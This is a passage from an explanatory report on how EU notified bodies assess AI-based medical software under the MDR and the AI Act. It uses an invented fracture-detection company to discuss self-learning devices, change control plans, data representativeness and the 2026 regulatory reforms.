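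Manufacturers can easily leave it too late to collect evidence from suppliers. Team-NB and IG-NB expect documentation of outsourced responsibilities "at the time of application". If a labelling firm did the work two years earlier, its staff may have left and it may have no duty to hand over their training records. The contract should therefore give the manufacturer access to the labelling instructions, the labellers' qualifications and the results of any checks. The older Johner Institute article also recommends that auditors ask whether the manufacturer has validated its own software for collecting and preparing data, although this software is not part of the device.

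The other questions in that article are useful for a rehearsal. One is why the manufacturer believes its results are "not just randomly correct". The article gives the example of a program that correctly reports a house in a picture but has recognised the sky instead. The fracture company could prepare by checking whether its software responds to the bone or to something else in the image, such as a plaster cast. Another question is whether a different model would have done better. The developers can answer it easily if they kept the results of the models they rejected.

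### When consultancies and assessors write the criteria together

Manufacturers benefit from this collaboration because assessors know which files fail, consultants know what companies find difficult, and a shared list reduces guesswork. In its older article, the Johner Institute argued for developing such criteria openly, with notified bodies, authorities and possibly the MDCG taking part. It predicted that with a joint approach "there would only be winners", and warned against developing the criteria in private without outside quality control.

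Johner Institut is not a neutral judge of that, because it sells help with meeting criteria it helped to write. The same article ends with an offer to review manufacturers' technical documentation. In an advertisement for its general audit guide, *Auditleitfaden* (2023), the institute promises buyers a head start because notified bodies use the guide too. Such marketing can make manufacturers think that the surest way to pass an audit is to hire the people who wrote the questions. Notified bodies have a different problem, because they are not allowed to advise their own clients, yet their employees help to write advice that those clients will read.

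The advice is general and public. Anyone can read the 2019 guideline for free, and its licence allows rival consultancies to use it in their work but forbids anyone to sell it. Manufacturers see the same criteria whether or not they pay the institute. There is no indication in these documents that a notified body has treated the institute's clients more leniently.

Despite this openness, consultants still have an incentive to make the list long, because they can help with every additional question. Johner and Molnar write that they kept to the requirements they considered particularly relevant and practicable. The list has since grown from about 160 criteria to 189 questions, but it grew after the notified bodies' associations had taken it over, so the consultancy's interests cannot fully explain the growth.

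## Devices that keep learning and other difficulties in certification

Technical documentation describes one version of a product. Some AI software could keep learning from patients' data after a hospital installs it, so within months the hospital would be using a different model from the one the notified body assessed. Team-NB and IG-NB discuss such products in a short chapter on whether AI is "certifiable".

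The associations start from the rule that manufacturers of all medical software must validate it before selling it, and that the notified body assesses the proof. Learning generally changes how a device performs. A change that exceeds a threshold may count as significant, in which case the device needs a new conformity assessment before it goes on the market. The associations add that manufacturers have had difficulty proving conformity for devices that update their own models in the field. Notified bodies therefore do not currently consider these devices "certifiable" unless the manufacturer takes measures that keep them operating safely within the validation described in the technical documentation.

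The associations allow certification under a condition, but they define neither the threshold nor the measures, and they leave each decision to the notified body. They also cite practical experience without reporting how many manufacturers have tried or why they failed.

### Frozen, retrained and self-learning software

The invented fracture company could update its software in different ways, or not at all.

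| Design | What changes after sale | What the original test covers | When a notified body can assess the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | Nothing in the model | The version in use | No change to assess |
| Retrained and re-released | The company replaces the model in every hospital | The old version only | Before the new release |
| Learning at each hospital | Each hospital's copy, separately | The copy as installed | No obvious moment |

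A frozen model is the easiest to assess, although it may become less accurate when a hospital buys new X-ray machines. If the company retrains the model, it can test the new version before any patient depends on it.

If the software learns at each hospital, a company with 40 customers soon has 40 different models. A department that takes 1,000 X-rays a month, 5% of which show a fracture, needs four months to collect 200 fractures, the number the company used in its original test. If the department's copy updates every week, it will have changed about 17 times by then, and nobody will have measured any one version on the department's own patients as precisely as in the original test.

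The software also needs correct answers to learn from, and the obvious source is the doctors' reports. If the software misses a fracture and a doctor relying on it misses it too, the software learns that the image was normal and becomes more likely to miss the next fracture like it. Team-NB and IG-NB include a question on the related problem of "performative prediction", where a model's predictions change the outcomes it predicts. They suggest observing a control group that the model has not affected, if necessary, and choosing or training a different model. Attackers can also feed false data to a device that learns in the field. Such poisoning attacks are the first example in the questionnaire's section on AI security.

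### Objections to the position on learning devices

Freezing a model also has risks. A device that adapts to a new X-ray machine within days could be safer than a frozen one that performs badly until the manufacturer notices. However, the manufacturer can get much of the same benefit by retraining the model and testing it before re-releasing it. The case for learning on site is stronger where hospitals differ so much that no single model suits them all, but a manufacturer would have to show that this is true of its product.

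The device could also test each update before it takes effect, by running the new version on a fixed set of images and rejecting it if it finds fewer than 90% of the fractures. This helps, but with 200 fractures in the set, a version whose true sensitivity is only 88% would still pass about 23% of the time. Weekly updates in 40 hospitals add up to 2,080 a year, so some inferior versions would probably pass. A larger set and a stricter limit would reduce that risk, but they would not solve another problem, which is that the fixed images may not represent a particular hospital's patients.

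A more convincing measure is to restrict what the device can learn. Suppose the model stays frozen and each hospital's copy adjusts only the threshold score for flagging an image, between two limits. Raising the threshold can only remove flags, so sensitivity is lowest at the upper limit and specificity is lowest at the lower one. By testing both limits, the manufacturer can find the worst sensitivity and the worst specificity across the range, at least for patients like those in its test. This design seems to fit the associations' exception, and describing it would also answer their question on how the manufacturer keeps outputs within the validated range.

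Manufacturers and assessors could also agree on changes in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer sets out what it may change, how it will test each change and which results would rule the change out. The US Food and Drug Administration has adopted such plans, and an international forum of regulators has followed with a guideline, according to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The fracture company's plan might allow retraining on images from new X-ray machines, provided that the new version does no worse on patients over 80. The plan would not cover reading CT scans. This approach works well for retrained models but is harder for continuous learning, because the manufacturer has to set limits for versions that do not exist yet and that nobody will examine one by one.

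The MDR currently has no explicit provision for these plans. Under its Annex IX, manufacturers must inform the notified body of planned substantial changes to their quality system or range of devices. If the notified body has certified a product's file individually, the manufacturer also needs its approval for changes that could affect safety or performance. Article 43(4) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does provide for planned changes to systems that continue to learn after sale. If the manufacturer determined the changes in advance and documented them for the first assessment, they are not a "substantial modification" and do not require a new assessment. But this does not override the MDR's rules on changes, and the Act's high-risk rules do not yet apply to medical devices.

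The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would revise the MDR and IVDR and bring the plans into device law. Notified bodies would have to distinguish between changes that need prior approval, those that need only prior notification, and those that need neither. Where appropriate, they would agree on a plan with the manufacturer. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* interprets this as preparation for adaptive technologies, and MedTech Europe (2026) strongly supports simpler change control. The proposal is not yet law, so a company with a learning device still depends on its notified body accepting the measures the company has taken.

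### Explanations, data and missing standards

Manufacturers of frozen models also face difficulties, some of which come from the questionnaire's wording. Question 15 in section 6.1.4 concerns the extent to which the manufacturer evaluates whether its results rest on "causal relationships (explainable AI)", but causality and explainability are different things. A heat map can show that the software responded to the wrist and not to a plaster cast, but it cannot prove that the fracture caused the flag. A manufacturer can reasonably answer that its model allows only a limited explanation, and a reviewer would struggle to turn that answer into a deficiency because the references are to general standards on quality management and software. Adding explanations can also create work, since in question 17 the associations want manufacturers to consider that users may overlook or misunderstand them.

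Access to representative data is a harder problem, and the questionnaire did not create it. Under question 15 in section 6.3.1, manufacturers explain why their data sets are large enough to represent subgroups, including where "race, regional and other differences" could affect safety. Suppose the fracture company wants 100 X-rays showing fractures from a group that makes up 2% of patients. If 5% of the group's X-rays show a fracture, the company would need about 100,000 unselected X-rays, unless it can search for patients in that group. Searching requires hospitals that record the characteristic and a legal basis for using it. Patients can also withdraw their consent. Team-NB and IG-NB expect a procedure for this, but do not say whether the manufacturer must retrain a model already trained on the withdrawn data.

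For medical devices in general, the Commission proposes to accept a wider range of clinical data and to promote computer simulation as evidence. These measures might shorten some studies, but they would not supply X-rays of patients missing from the hospitals' records.

The associations refer to general AI standards because there are too few for medical devices. This shortage is a fault of the wider system, but manufacturers answering the questionnaire have to deal with it. For example, question 8 in section 6.2.4 is whether the manufacturer has identified and evaluated the gaps between ISO/IEC 23894, on risk management for AI, and EN ISO 14971, on risk management for medical devices. Every small company that answers this question repeats work that a standards committee could do once.

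The European standards meant to support the AI Act are late. The first, a draft on quality management called prEN 18286, entered public enquiry on 30 October 2025, although the target had been April, according to the website MedDeviceGuide. Even the finished standard would not automatically give a presumption of conformity with the MDR.

### Uneven assessments, time and capacity

Most of the public evidence on delays and inconsistency concerns medical devices in general. The European Commission summarises an evaluation of both regulations in the memorandum to its proposal, without separate results for AI. It reports that notified bodies and national authorities do not apply the law consistently enough, and that parts of conformity assessment are too complex, slow and costly.

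According to the evaluation, these problems are connected. The designation of notified bodies is slow and fragmented, which limits capacity and makes their supervision uneven. Uneven supervision contributes to differences in how they assess devices. Assessments then take longer when clinical evidence is incomplete or when notified bodies judge it differently. By December 2025, member states had designated 51 notified bodies under the MDR and 19 under the IVDR. These totals do not show how many have staff who can judge a machine learning model, which matters more to the fracture company.

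The Commission also asked for comments before drafting the proposal and received 427 valid submissions. Companies and business associations sent 61% of them. Academic and research institutions sent 31, notified bodies sent five, and consumer organisations sent one. The complaints about cost may be justified, but the people who would bear the risk of weaker assessment had little part in this consultation.

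Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, gives a different cause in its *Contribution to the Call for Evidence*, an October 2025 letter about the AI Act. It writes that frequent rule changes leave manufacturers unevenly prepared, so they submit incomplete files that need further rounds of review. Team-NB wants clear rules for billing this extra work, and compensation so that notified bodies do not have to give up for economic reasons. The Commission's proposal would instead lower fees for small manufacturers and let the Commission set fee levels. Team-NB has a financial interest in its account and supplies no figures, but the evaluation also lists incomplete evidence among the causes of delay.

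The questionnaire could reduce the number of incomplete files by showing manufacturers what to prepare. It does less to make assessments consistent, because it sets no pass mark. The Commission wants the authorities responsible for notified bodies to act as an "ombudsperson" in disputes with manufacturers. This would at least give the fracture company someone to turn to if it considered a demand for more data unreasonable.

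The independent paper on digital ageism criticises the rules, and the questionnaire partly addresses that criticism with questions on bias and on differences between patient groups. Critics could still object that a voluntary list is a poor substitute for a legal requirement.

### What the questionnaire leaves out by omitting the AI Act

Team-NB and IG-NB leave out the Act's specific requirements but acknowledge a "considerable overlap" with existing rules and standards. They also take their definition of an AI system from the Act, including the words "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The table compares the two texts, using the Act's articles as adopted in 2024.

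| Subject | Questionnaire | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Collection, representativeness, bias, labelling and processing (section 6.3) | Article 10 |
| Risk management | Risks from AI, from wrong inputs and from unsuitable populations (section 6.1.4) | Article 9, which also covers fundamental rights |
| Reliance on the output | Whether users check results (section 6.5.3) | Article 14, on human oversight |
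| Automatic event logs | No question under software requirements | Articles 12 and 19 |
| Duties of organisations that use the system | Outside its scope | Article 26 |

A company with good answers on data and risk has done much of the work that the AI Act requires. It still has to check for risks to fundamental rights, which none of the 33 questions on intended use and stakeholder requirements mentions. The Act's logging duty may require changes to the software, so a company that discovers it late could have to rebuild and retest a finished product.

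MDCG 2025-6 (MDCG, 2025) explains how the AI Act applies alongside the MDR and IVDR. The MDR and IVDR address the risks of medical software, but do not explicitly address those specific to AI. The AI Act adds requirements for these risks, and the MDCG describes the result as a "simultaneous and complementary application" of both sets of rules to devices that contain high-risk AI. One notified body may assess compliance with both sets together, which would spare the manufacturer a second procedure.

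The MDCG also warns against equating the Act's "deployer" with the MDR's "user". For example, a patient who uses a diagnostic app at home is a user under the MDR but not a deployer under the Act, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. Manufacturers therefore cannot simply reuse their description of users to work out who has duties under the Act.

Notified bodies can only carry out a joint assessment if they are authorised to do so. In the October 2025 letter, Team-NB and the official coordination group for medical notified bodies warned that a lack of notified bodies would "massively hinder" the application of the Act and cause long waiting times for innovative products. They want authorities to rely on existing designations, since notified bodies already certify AI products under official supervision. This would avoid duplicate checks, but a designation under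 the MDR does not by itself show that an organisation can assess risks to fundamental rights.

### The reforms as of December 2026

The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for medical devices by one year, to 2 August 2028. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). The previous date for medical devices was August 2027, as Team-NB's letter correctly states. MedTech Europe gives it as August 2026, but that was the date for a separate list of high-risk uses.

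The industry had wanted more than the final compromise gave it. In March 2026, Parliament supported moving the MDR and IVDR from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, according to IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"*. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A laws, but most do not apply directly to products under Section B laws, so devices would have been regulated mainly through device law. The compromise negotiated with the Council did not include the move. MedTech Europe complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI obtained an exemption and medical devices did not. Parliament adopted the compromise on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

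The same move is part of COM(2025) 1023, the Commission's December 2025 proposal to revise the MDR and IVDR, so Taylor Wessing expects the overlap to be settled mainly through that revision. Parliament's health committee voted on the proposal on 3 December 2026 and, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, largely kept the Commission's text, with some changes. The present rules apply until Parliament and the Council agree on the proposal.

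The revision would also change Rule 11, which now puts most medical software in class IIa or higher. According to the law firm Gleiss Lutz, software for purposes such as diagnosis and treatment would generally fall into class I if its output brings a clinical benefit. Baker McKenzie (2025) points out that manufacturers of devices that move down to class I would no longer need a notified body. They would still have to meet Annex I, but no outside assessor would ask them about labels or patients over 80 before they sold the product.

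This change could take software out of the AI Act's high-risk rules even without the move to Section B. Under Article 6(1) of the Act as adopted in 2024, AI in a regulated product is high-risk only if the product needs a third-party assessment. A diagnostic program that no longer needed a notified body would not meet that condition.

Products that stay in class IIa or IIb would also receive less scrutiny. The notified body could assess the file of one representative device for a group, a category or the manufacturer's entire portfolio, and could carry out surveillance audits every two years if there were no safety issues. If the representative device contained no AI, the reviewer might never open the file of a device that did.

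TÜV-Verband, the association of inspection companies, opposes much of this. In its *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), it warned in September that the revision would take medical devices out of the AI Act. On the day of the committee's vote, it again objected to fewer independent checks and to exemptions from the Act, which suggests that the committee kept both in some form. TÜV-Verband's members earn money from inspections, and MedTech Europe's members save money when there are fewer. We can't judge from these interests whether a manufacturer would have noticed the 30 older patients in its test set without an independent check.

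If the revision takes effect before 2 August 2028 and still includes the move to Section B, most of the Act's high-risk requirements may never apply directly to medical devices. If it takes effect later, manufacturers will have to comply with both sets of rules until then.
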